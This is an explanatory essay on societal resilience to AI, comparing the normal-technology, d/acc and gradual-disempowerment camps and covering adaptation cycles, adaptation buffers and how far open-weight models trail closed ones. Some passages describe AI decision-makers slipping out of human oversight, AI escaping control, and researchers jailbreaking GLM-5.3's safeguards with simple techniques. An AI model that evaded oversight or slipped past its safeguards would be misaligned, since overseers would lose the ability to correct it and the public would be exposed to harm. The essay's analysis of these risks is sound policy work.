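# Societal resilience to AI: where optimists and structural-risk theorists agree

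## The three camps and what each means by resilience

Societal resilience to artificial intelligence (AI) is a society's capacity to withstand harm from AI, adapt to it and keep its core functions. In AI safety, in the usual sense, engineers work on the system itself. They train it to refuse dangerous requests, test it, and try to keep it from acting against its users. People who work on resilience mostly take the system as given and change what surrounds it. For example, a hospital is more resilient to an AI-assisted cyberattack if it can treat patients while its computers are down, and so is a software company that fixes flaws in its software before an attacker finds them.

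Three groups of writers disagree about most of what AI will do, but all now recommend measures to make society more resilient to it. The first expects AI to spread slowly and stay under human control. The second fears superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) and, almost as much, whoever would take charge of preventing it, so it wants to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves. The third expects people to gradually lose control of the economy, culture and the state, without any single disaster. If the three groups want the same things, which is not obvious, governments could act without first deciding who is right about AI.

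### What each camp expects and fears

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named the slow-and-controllable view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products and adopting those products, and they argue that the later stages determine how quickly AI changes society. Their main example is electricity, which did little for measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners gained much from it only after they had redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers.

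Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to take decades. One study they cite found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are old by the field's standards, but the argument doesn't depend on them or on AI methods improving slowly. They say it applies even if progress in methods speeds up arbitrarily, because benefits and risks both arise mainly when people deploy the technology. A run of startling new models therefore wouldn't refute the argument, but rapid adoption in high-stakes work would come much closer to doing so. They suggest continuing to track how quickly new applications are adopted.

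They worry mostly about people using AI on other people. They list inequality, concentration of power, heavy job losses in particular occupations, a weakened press, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding. In catastrophic misalignment, an advanced system acts against the intent of its makers or users and does enormous damage. They class this as a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They want to keep a democratic society in which people control AI. They leave out military AI, which they say needs its own analysis.

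Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, would consider that omission a large one, because he thinks militaries are the most likely to be responsible if superintelligence ends in disaster. His November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) reported as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, described AI as a new type of mind that might overtake the human one, rather than just another technology like the telephone or the aeroplane. As an alternative to both headlong acceleration and a halt, he proposed "d/acc", where the d stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) summarised the idea as building technologies that shift the balance between attack and defence towards defence, without handing more power to central authorities.

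Buterin thinks superintelligence could take five years or fifty. He fears that it will kill people or permanently disempower them, but he also fears centralised control as the remedy. He argues that central authorities are often the source of the risk, citing the Covid pandemic, which research funded by several major governments may have started, and the World Health Organization's years-long delay in acknowledging that the virus was airborne. In 2023 he ran nine online polls asking whether people would rather see advanced AI monopolised by one body or delayed ten years for everyone, and a majority chose delay in every poll. The polls were small and reached people who follow him, so they are weak evidence of public opinion, but they reflect his own view. He wants to preserve human agency, meaning both freedom from interference (by other people, governments or machines) and the knowledge and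 resources to shape one's own life.

His 2025 essay opens by imagining what success would look like. It is 2042 and a new virus is spreading. Wastewater monitoring stopped the previous two potential pandemics early. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the price serves as a forecast, give a 60% chance of at least 10,000 cases this time. Owners of pocket air testers download an update that detects the virus, and open-source instructions for making a vaccine are due within weeks. Air filtering has already cut transmission heavily. Without any lockdown or mandate, the virus can no longer sustain its spread once 60% of people wear masks when the tester beeps and stay home when they test positive.

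The remaining camp worries about a future in which nothing so visible goes wrong. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) assume no sudden jump in capability and no machine plotting to seize power. They argue that institutions serve people reasonably well today partly because they need people's work and cooperation, and that this reason weakens as AI becomes the more competitive alternative. They fear an irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, which could be comfortable for a long while but which they think could end in human extinction. In a milder version, which they call relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth and may even grow richer, but lose any real say in what the economy is for. They want to protect people's influence and do not accept welfare as a substitute, but they say nobody has a concrete, plausible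 plan for protecting it.

The optimists and the pessimists both expect change to come in increments. Narayanan and Kapoor find this reassuring because it gives people and institutions time to adapt. Kulveit and colleagues think it makes the process hard to resist, since each step looks sensible to whoever takes it.

The underlying disagreement is about what competition rewards. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, and that market forces will mostly bring this about, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Kulveit and colleagues predict that firms which insist on strict human oversight will lose to firms that hand over control. Both could be right at different times. While AI makes mistakes that people can catch, oversight pays for itself. Once those mistakes become rare, a human reviewer costs money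 and catches little, and the pessimistic prediction becomes more plausible. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this. They say that having a person approve every decision usually decays into rubber-stamping or loses out to a less safe competitor, and they hope instead for cheaper forms of control, such as audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. The two camps would need evidence from practice to settle whether those controls leave people with real influence or only nominal roles.

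### Resilience as a way of governing technology

Only one of the three camps makes resilience its central term. Narayanan and Kapoor take their definition from Marchant and Stevens, who described four approaches to governing an emerging technology. Two apply before any harm occurs. In risk analysis, regulators estimate the dangers and set rules to match, while under precaution they hold a technology back as long as its dangers remain uncertain. The other two deal with harm after it occurs. Liability makes whoever caused the harm pay for it, and resilience prepares a society to cope with it. Marchant and Stevens thought the first two approaches suited AI poorly because its risks are so hard to determine before people use a system. Liability works better, but it is difficult to apply when nobody can prove what caused the harm, and it may discourage useful development.

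They defined resilience most simply as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". In their longer definition, a resilience approach accepts change as inevitable and tries to manage it so that the original system's core values and functions survive. It need not try to keep things stable. A resilient system comes through a shock with essentially the same function, structure and feedbacks, and therefore the same identity.

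Narayanan and Kapoor add a distinction between shocks and harms. Someone steals the weights of a leading company's model (the numbers that the model learned in training and that make it work), or a developer publishes such weights for anyone to download, or a new system suddenly makes a bioterrorist's task easier. Each is a shock, and none has hurt anybody yet. Resilience in their sense has two jobs: to make harm less likely when a shock arrives, and to make the harm less severe when it happens anyway. One can write the expected harm from some type of shock as a product:

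expected harm = (chance of the shock) × (chance that it leads to harm) × (severity of the harm)

Resilience policy addresses the last two factors. Nonproliferation, which means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI, addresses the first, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject it as unenforceable and brittle. The product also shows why their version of resilience is only partly an after-the-fact approach, since damage control happens after the shock but somebody has to pay for it and build it beforehand.

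They sort the policies that would do this into four groups:

- Protection for the foundations of democracy, especially those that AI weakens, such as a free press and equitable labour markets.
- Groundwork for later action: money for research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government, public understanding of AI, international cooperation, and more trust within the divided AI community itself.
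- Measures that help whatever AI turns out to be, including early warning systems, defences against known risks, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, compulsory reporting of adverse events, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
- Measures that spread AI and the authority over it: competition, including through the release of open models, wide access to AI for defence, and several regulators in place of one.

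Narayanan and Kapoor call all their proposals except spreading AI "no regret" policies, and they hope people with very different beliefs about where AI is heading can agree on them. They acknowledge that spreading AI would help if AI is normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They still cautiously recommend it for now, and they ask policymakers to become better prepared to change course.

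Buterin and the disempowerment theorists mostly use other terms, so restating their views in terms of resilience may lose something. Buterin's general term is defence. When he writes about resilience, he mostly means physical things, such as the solar panels and batteries that keep a household running without the grid. The paper by Kulveit and colleagues hardly uses the word. It appears in a quotation from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes AI risks that accumulate and wear down a society's resilience until some event triggers a collapse. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the same work by Kasirzadeh as close to their own concerns, but doubt that the result would be existential. The closest phrase that Kulveit and colleagues use themselves is "Making institutions more robust to human obsolescence," which is an item on a list of proposals.

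The translation is fair on one reading of Marchant and Stevens. Their definition includes feedbacks, and disempowerment theorists expect the feedbacks between people and institutions to fail. An economy that kept growing after it stopped responding to people's wishes would have changed its identity, so it would not count as resilient. But a finance ministry might reasonably consider production the core function of an economy, and on that reading the same economy would be resilient. The definition does not specify which functions are core or who decides, so two camps can accept it while meaning to preserve different things.

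### Risks that no single actor causes

The disempowerment argument is one of several concerns about structural risk. The term comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), which argues that the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse leaves too much out. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, like a self-driving car that misreads the road. In misuse, someone does harm deliberately or unscrupulously. Both categories focus on the last link in the causal chain, the faulty machine or the bad actor, and suggest that changing that link would have prevented the harm.

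Structural risk arises from the incentives and competition among many actors. The cause of a risk is structural if better behaviour by any one actor would leave the level of risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off. Their historical example is the European railway network before 1914. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and so helped to bring on a war that many of them entered for defensive reasons. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but the example illustrates how trains that ran as designed, and that nobody misused, could still have made a catastrophe more likely.

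Competition can also affect how safely machines operate. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The case is both an accident and a structural failure, which suggests that it is better to ask how each category applies to an event than to assign the event to only one.

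Narayanan and Kapoor also cite Uber, but draw nearly the opposite lesson. They write that the company's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax approach to safety and that Uber was eventually forced to sell it, while Waymo, the most cautious of the four firms they compare, came out ahead. They consider races to the bottom extremely common, citing steamboats, mining and meatpacking among the examples, and say that such races end once regulators make companies bear the consequences of their carelessness. The structural theorists focus on the pressure before the crash, and the normal-technology camp focuses on how the market responded afterwards. Both accounts fit the facts. The second is reassuring only where a society can survive the first few failures and can tell who caused them, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give social media as a case where attribution was hard, the market did not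 correct the problem, and regulators were slow.

The gap is wider between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that no authority stands above states to impose the sort of rules that restrained industrial races. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the harms of careless AI deployment fall mainly on the careless country, so governments have no straightforward reason to race. This is a fair point about hospitals and cars, but it does not apply to weapons, which they exclude, or address the worry of Kulveit and colleagues that countries that hold back to keep their people in charge will fall behind those that do not.

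### Agreement on measures and agreement on words

People who disagree this deeply can still act together. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) observed in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that the parties to a legal controversy often agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. For example, a Kantian and a utilitarian can support the same speed limit. When the parties can't agree on an abstraction, they turn to something more particular. In his Tanner Lectures, Sunstein suggested that such agreements also play a large role outside the law, including in democratic discussion.

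Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed applying the idea to AI policy, where researchers working on present harms, such as biased algorithms, disagreed with those working on the long-term dangers of advanced AI. In their view, a theoretical dispute can be suspended if nobody seems likely to resolve it soon and both sides share an urgent practical problem. Their argument was partly historical. Scientists who maintained a high level of consensus on concrete goals helped prepare the ground for the 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles, while nanotechnology researchers, who fell out in public in the early 2000s, arguably lost a chance to shape policy on their own field. Stix and Maas treat the approach as a stopgap that may break down and may hide a lack of real convergence.

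The disagreement among the three resilience camps seems to meet both conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that evidence will ever resolve the difference in worldviews, and all three camps want action soon. But in the case Stix and Maas described, the two communities were mainly competing for attention, and work on biased algorithms does not make advanced AI more dangerous. Here, some measures do conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor say that compromise is unlikely to work, because releasing open models may lower one camp's risk while raising another's. An incompletely theorised agreement lets people set their reasons aside, but it cannot help where one side's reasons imply that the measure does harm.

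*Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) distinguishes agreements on particular practices from agreements on abstract formulations, such as "freedom of speech". Sunstein thought abstract agreements were crucial to making constitutions, but they can conceal large disagreements about particular cases, according to an entry in the Legal Theory Lexicon (2004). "Resilience" is an abstract formulation. Two camps are in practical agreement when they would back the same concrete measure, whatever their reasons. They are in merely verbal agreement when they use the same word for measures that differ or conflict.

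In the founding texts, the camps sometimes want the same measure and sometimes use the same term for different measures. Buterin promotes prediction markets as a way for communities to judge what is true and what is coming, and Kulveit and colleagues want investment in conditional prediction markets to help humanity steer its own course. Both could fund the same project. They differ more on early warning. Narayanan and Kapoor list early warning systems among the measures that everyone should support, and they want monitoring of AI use, risks and failures. Kulveit and colleagues want early warning of feedback loops that erode human influence, and the figures they would collect include AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. A government office could report AI accidents very well without collecting any of these figures.

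The same goes for the essay that launched d/acc. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, noted that people who want to speed AI up and people who want to slow it down had both praised it. Their praise may mean that they found a programme they could share, or only that they liked the same phrase.

To tell the two apart, we can ask four things about any proposal: what it protects, against what, who does the protecting, and what would make its backers change course. The camps differ noticeably on who should do the protecting. Narayanan and Kapoor want control at the lowest possible level, with users and the organisations that deploy AI ahead of developers and governments. Buterin looks to open-source builders and new ways of funding them. Kulveit and colleagues need regulators and international coordination for much of what they propose, even though they expect the state,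 among other institutions, to drift away from its citizens.

The founding texts give less detail about changing course. Narayanan and Kapoor call for readiness in case the trajectory of AI changes, but set no threshold for how much change would justify a different approach. Buterin would start with legal liability, and would support a temporary cut in the world's computing power if persuaded that liability was too weak. Kulveit and colleagues list the point at which human influence becomes critically compromised as an open research question.

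## How adaptation reduces harm from a given AI capability

Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between shocks and harms gives a hospital or ministry no guidance on what to do once a dangerous capability exists. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), published a year earlier, sets out a more detailed scheme. It defines societal adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. Because the definition holds fixed what AI can do and who has it, it excludes training a model to refuse dangerous requests and keeping the model private. Bernardi and colleagues call such measures capability-modifying and compare them to cutting carbon emissions, whereas adaptation is more like adjusting to the climate change that happens anyway.

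AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a newsletter version of the argument, uses the car as its main historical example. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, although the number of vehicles kept growing and cars weren't getting slower. Crumple zones, seatbelts and airbags helped, as did speed limits, safety campaigns and growing intolerance of drink-driving.

Bernardi and colleagues say society will need more adaptation because AI keeps getting cheaper to build. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, by one estimate, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Regulators can watch a handful of large developers, but monitoring everyone who can afford to build a model that was recently state of the art would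 be impractical and disturbingly intrusive. Safeguards inside the model also fail, because some developers leave them out and anyone who has the weights can often remove them cheaply. Safeguards can block legitimate uses too, since withholding virology from a model to hinder bioterrorists also makes it useless to medical students studying the subject. Bernardi and colleagues still consider limits on capability crucial, and their main worry about the paper is that people will read it as a call to neglect them.

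### From a capability to its harms

The scheme is a causal chain with five steps. A developer builds a system (development), people get access to it (diffusion), someone uses it in a way that could do damage (use), that use leads to a first harmful event (initial harm), and the event has wider consequences (impact). Capability-modifying measures act on development and diffusion. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly, defence makes that use less likely to cause harm, and remedy limits the consequences of the initial harm.

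Bernardi and colleagues illustrate this with spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a fraudulent message tailored to one recipient. In their example, the criminal uses a general-purpose AI model to produce such messages automatically, aiming to get sensitive information from a company's computers. The company can practise avoidance by making its staff's names and contact details harder to find, and the government can do so by threatening punishment. The threat counts as avoidance because it deters criminals before they act.

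For defence, the company can train its staff to recognise such messages, install software that flags suspicious ones, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, each time with a colleague's approval. If the company makes weapons and the criminal gets in anyway, the criminal might sell the documents to a foreign state, which could copy a weapon or find its weak points. As a remedy, the company could have put false documents among the real ones. The government could also make working for the buyer less attractive to the company's engineers, because the documents are often not enough without the know-how of the people who wrote them. In the newsletter version, the thieves want money, and the remedy is insurance or compensation for the victims.

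Improvements at each step multiply. To take invented numbers, suppose criminals send 1,000 messages, 2% of them lead to a break-in, and a break-in costs $50,000 on average. The expected loss is $1 million. If avoidance halves the number of messages, defence halves the success rate and remedy halves the cost, the loss falls to $125,000. But if a better model then lets criminals send ten times as many messages, the loss rises to $1.25 million, more than before anyone adapted. Adaptation can therefore reduce the harm from a given capability while total harm grows. This is a good reason to take seriously what Bernardi and colleagues say about keeping limits on capability.

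### When AI makes the decisions

Bernardi and colleagues also apply the scheme to a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, the case closest to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Here the use is growing reliance on AI for decisions in companies, governments and armies. The initial harm is that AI alone makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale, and nobody can oversee them effectively. The impact ranges from individual bad decisions to a possibly catastrophic loss of control over society.

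For avoidance, they suggest that regulators limit automation in certain high-stakes roles until AI systems have proved trustworthy, much as drug regulators require trials. For defence, they list human approval of certain decisions (a 2023 bill in the US Senate would have required it for launching nuclear weapons), audits of AI decisions before anyone acts on them, protection for whistleblowers, and heavy investment in making AI systems act as people wish. As a remedy, agencies could remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, roughly as antitrust authorities act against companies that harm consumers.

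Gradual loss of control to AI fits the chain less easily than phishing does. Nobody needs to intend harm, so there may be nobody to deter. Each institution may find that AI does the job better or more cheaply. It is also harder to say when the initial harm occurs than it is with a stolen password. Bernardi and colleagues concede that in cases without malice, what counts as the initial harm is partly stipulated. For example, a board of directors that gradually stops questioning its software's advice may never notice when it lost control.

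The protective measures also depend on the human control they are meant to protect. Bernardi and colleagues note that AI may come to produce work and audit trails that people can't check unaided, so auditors would have to rely on AI too. Removing an AI system from a critical post requires an agency that still has the power and judgement to do it, and by then that agency may have automated its own decisions. Making AI systems act as people wish seems to be a change to the model, which the definition of adaptation excludes.

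Another difficulty is what counts as a remedy. Bernardi and colleagues note in a footnote that people who lose their jobs to AI could receive more in compensation than they used to earn. Kulveit and colleagues would not count this as a full remedy, because it does not restore lost influence. Bernardi and colleagues offer their examples only as an aid to brainstorming, and make no claims about how likely the threats are or how good the measures are. The scheme helps generate ideas in both cases, but it gives much more reason for confidence in the first.

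### The adaptation cycle

A list of measures soon goes out of date, so Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep adapting. A resilient society can repeat a cycle of three steps:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks that advanced AI creates or makes worse.
2. Identify possible responses and assess them.
3. Implement the suitable ones and measure how well they work.

The measurements then inform the next risk assessment. Unlike Marchant and Stevens's definition, this one doesn't mention core functions, which may make it easier for optimists and structural-risk theorists to share.

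Information for the first step can come before or after a model's release. Before a developer trains a model, reports of large training runs indicate where new capabilities are likely to appear. Before release, developers and outside testers can check the model for dangerous abilities. After release, usage statistics show where people rely on it, and incident reports show what has gone wrong. Earlier information leaves more time to prepare but involves more guesswork. Bernardi and colleagues cite an early response by two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, which expected AI to become good at finding software flaws and invested in protecting infrastructure before that ability spread.

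The second step sometimes requires an invention, as with the airbag. Well-informed societies get stuck at the third step. They took decades to act against smoking after its effects were widely understood, and the link between smoking and disease is far simpler than most links between AI and harm. Bernardi and colleagues name three obstacles: too few people share an understanding of what needs to be done, institutions lack the money, skill or authority to do it, and countries fail to coordinate. They add that some damage may be permanent if nobody stops it in time. For instance, mass unemployment that has already destabilised a country would be harder to deal with than the first stages of automation.

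### Adaptation buffers

The cycle therefore has a deadline. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time defenders have to get ready. The buffer begins when we know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and ends at the deadline, when models with that ability are widely available.

Toner's argument depends on two trends: the best models cost more and more to train, while the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly. A policy aimed at the frontier, meaning the most advanced systems of the day, has to cover only a few very large projects, while one aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, has to cover more people each year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually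 have to monitor anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She concludes that society cannot indefinitely keep a fixed capability from people who would misuse it, but can use the time before it spreads.

One way to lengthen a buffer is to delay wide availability for a limited time. Toner thinks it is useful for the newest models to stay private while open equivalents follow months or years later. The other way is to recognise the capability sooner, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. When she wrote, she believed the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens.

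Defenders can use part of a buffer to adopt defensive AI. Bernardi and colleagues, citing Buterin, suggest that governments encourage companies to provide it, since the best systems may stay ahead of those that are widely available. Toner agrees up to a point, but most of her examples are slower, more ordinary measures, such as helping infrastructure operators rework their security, stockpiling protective equipment and planning for recovery after an attack.

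She doubts we would cope if several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and geopolitical turmoil. Even a single buffer could be too short if someone found a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking. She limits her argument to misuse. She excludes oversight of frontier models, where controls on advanced chips are more realistic because so few actors can build the necessary computing clusters. She also excludes AI systems that escape human control because, she says, people have long experience with the misuse of powerful tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. Her argument therefore leaves out much of what Buterin and Kulveit and colleagues fear.

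### How far open models trail the best closed ones

A buffer ends, at the latest, when someone publishes the weights of a capable model. As the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, people can then copy the weights, remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody can monitor it, and the developer can't take it back.

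The latest estimate of the general gap between open-weight and closed models is about three months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) took the best open-weight model's score on an index of many tests and found the first day a publicly available closed model had done as well. As of 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. That figure matters more for defenders, because it is how long they had before anyone could download a model that capable. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

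The gap seems to be longer for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI's Alexander Barry estimated that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. AISI had tested GLM-5.3's predecessor that summer and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The two organisations use different tests, so we can't tell from their figures whether the gap has widened again.

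All these numbers depend on what one measures. *How far behind are open models* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even without meaning to, so public scores may make open models look better than they are. The lag can also differ between capabilities of the same model. Maier (2026) reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately reduced that model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) before releasing the weights.

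At least one buffer has already run out. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026). In August Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which can also build complete exploits. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. So the defenders had about four months, and perhaps less, since R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that two security firms achieved results comparable to Mythos's within weeks using older open-weight models.

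Those months were spent mostly on finding flaws. Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions*, a review of the period since April, concludes that the new models sped up the discovery of flaws more than their repair. A fix also protects users only once it reaches them, and Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, showed that GLM-5.3 can turn a fix into a working exploit in the meantime for about $1,000.

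The buffer can be longer than the lag, because Raschka counts the lag from a closed model's public release, and laboratories may have had equally good models in private before then. A laboratory that warned hospitals as soon as it saw a dangerous capability in its own tests would lengthen their buffer without delaying any release.

### Delay and preparation

An invented example shows how these times interact. Suppose that in six months someone will publish the weights of a model that can break into hospital networks. Hospitals start preparing today and need 14 months to replace old equipment, train staff and rehearse for an attack. They are then exposed for eight months. In general,

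months exposed = months needed to prepare − months until the capability is public

or zero, if the result is negative. The government could arrange a three-month delay in the release, halve the preparation time with money and technical help, or do both.

| Measure | Capability public after | Hospitals ready after | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 months | 14 months | 8 |
| Three-month delay | 9 months | 14 months | 5 |
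| Preparation time halved | 6 months | 7 months | 1 |
| Both | 9 months | 7 months | 0 |

A month of delay reduces exposure here as much as a month saved in preparation, and removing the exposure completely takes both measures. Delay can reduce exposure by more than the table suggests. If 100 hospitals finish preparing at an even pace over the 14 months, their combined exposure is about 229 months without the delay and 89 months with it. The delay cuts the total by about 60% because it spares many hospitals from any exposure.

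Delaying release achieves nothing, however, if the hospitals don't use the extra time to prepare. If they start only once the weights are out, they are exposed for 14 months whether the release comes in month six or month nine. Delay is also less useful when preparation is fast. If preparation takes only seven months, the first month of delay closes the gap and the other two only provide a margin for error. Those two months also have drawbacks, because holding models back delays their benefits and makes developers' claims harder to verify, as Lawfare notes.

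Delay can therefore support resilience. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages because this gives society more time to adapt. Delay and resilience compete when they draw on the same money or political effort, or when a delay keeps defenders from using the model they need to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nonproliferation is unenforceable, but this objection is weaker against a short delay than against a permanent ban. A company can hold back its own weights for three months without any enforcement, although this only helps if no competitor publishes an equally capable model first.

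Preparing for a series of capabilities is harder than preparing for one. Suppose that after the first capability, another becomes public every five months, and that each requires its own seven months of preparation, which hospitals start as soon as they finish preparing for the last. With a three-month delay on every release, the capabilities become public in months 9, 14, 19 and 24, and the hospitals are ready for them in months 7, 14, 21 and 28. They are in time for the first and second, two months late for the third and four months late for the fourth. From month 29 onwards, they are always exposed to at least one capability they haven't finished preparing for. Without the delays, they would have been one, three, five and seven months late, so the delays help every time, but the hospitals still fall two months further behind with each round.

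Adaptation keeps up only if each round takes no longer than the interval between new capabilities. Delaying every release by the same amount doesn't change that interval, but slower development would lengthen it. Faster rounds of adaptation would also help, as would preparation that covers several threats at once. For instance, a hospital that can work without computers is better prepared for many kinds of attack, including some that nobody has forecast.

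Much of the disagreement about speed is about these two intervals. In the example's terms, Narayanan and Kapoor expect each round to end before the next capability arrives. But the slow adoption that reassures them also slows protection. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic of open release says that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. If hospitals take years to adopt useful AI because of old equipment, tight budgets and procurement rules, they will probably take years to adopt defences for the same reasons.

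## Sudden shocks and the slow loss of human influence

An adaptation buffer has a deadline because some harms are shocks, which begin at a definite point. For example, someone publishes a model's weights, and a hospital has to cope with the attacks that follow. Kulveit and colleagues worry more about drift, a change so gradual that it has no clear date. Most tests of resilience measure how well a system gets through a shock, so a society could keep passing them while its people lost their influence.

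### Why institutions serve people

The disempowerment argument starts from the claim that large institutions do roughly what people want, despite wars and pollution. As Kulveit and colleagues describe it, people keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy. People also influence them without trying, because firms need workers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and culture develops through human minds. A government that treats its people badly enough faces strikes, emigration and perhaps revolt. People can easily overlook how much this dependence protects them, since nobody has seen a modern society without it.

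In the next step of the argument, AI removes this dependence by becoming a cheaper or better alternative to people in most roles, including decision-making, art and companionship. People could lose influence without anyone intending it. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with a financial firm whose AI trading systems beat its rivals' human traders, and with politicians who win elections with the help of AI advisers. Competitors then copy these early adopters. Later in the scenario, a company's board tries to overrule its AI and the share price collapses, because the AI had the better strategy. Officials find that they no longer understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them.

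AI may also pursue an institution's existing incentives more single-mindedly than people do. A media company already profits from content that is hard to put down, but some of its employees have qualms about it, and a few of them resign or talk to journalists. If AI systems replace those employees, their objections will no longer restrain the company.

Finally, losses in one system spread to the others. Firms that profit from replacing people can spend those profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. A state that gets most of its revenue from those firms has less reason to listen to voters. If AI produces most of what people read and watch, it influences what they want and whether they think it wise to hand over more decisions to AI.

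This spread could in principle work in people's favour, because a healthy democracy can redistribute income and a healthy culture can defend democracy. Kulveit (2025), in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, reports hearing such arguments constantly. When he says that people will lose economic power, others reply that the state will redistribute wealth. When he says that states will need their citizens less, they reply that culture and democratic institutions will hold. He finds each reply reasonable by itself, but objects that all these safeguards weaken for the same reason, so none can be relied on to make up for the others.

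A shared cause can make it more likely that several systems fail together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the economy, the state and culture each have a 30% chance of failing to protect human influence. If the failures are independent, there is a 2.7% chance that all three systems fail. Now suppose the systems fail only if AI makes most human work unnecessary, which has a 50% chance of happening. If it happens, each system has an independent 60% chance of failing. Each system's overall chance of failing is still 30%, but the chance that all three fail is now 10.8%, four times as high.

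### Losing a say and losing a living

Kulveit and colleagues describe a relative kind of disempowerment, in which people still live comfortably, and an absolute kind, in which they no longer control enough resources to look after themselves.

A shrinking share of the economy can eventually leave people poorer, even if they first become richer. Suppose people receive 60 units of income in an economy that produces 100. Output grows tenfold while their share falls to 10%, so they receive 100 units. They are two-thirds richer, but a much smaller share of the economy responds to what they buy. Then output grows tenfold again and their share falls to 0.5%. They receive 50 units, less than they started with, and have to compete for land and energy with AI-run organisations that have almost 200 times as much to spend. A government could prevent this second stage through taxes and transfers, but by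 then people would have to persuade it to act when it no longer needed them.

### The comparison with oil states

The closest thing to evidence for this argument comes from rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil and depend less on their citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would likewise have little incentive to ensure its citizens are represented.

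*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) draws the same comparison and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments provide fairly generously for their citizens while giving them little political power. The two countries are therefore better examples of relative disempowerment.

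Norway is the obvious counterexample. As *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable* (2025) points out, Norway puts the state's petroleum revenue into a fund that invests for long-run public benefit, and it remains one of the world's most democratic countries. But Norway was already a democracy with capable institutions when it found oil in the late 1960s, which suggests that a country can receive such revenue and stay democratic if it builds the institutions first. AI profits may also be harder to capture than oil revenue, because a company can move profits abroad but not an oil field.

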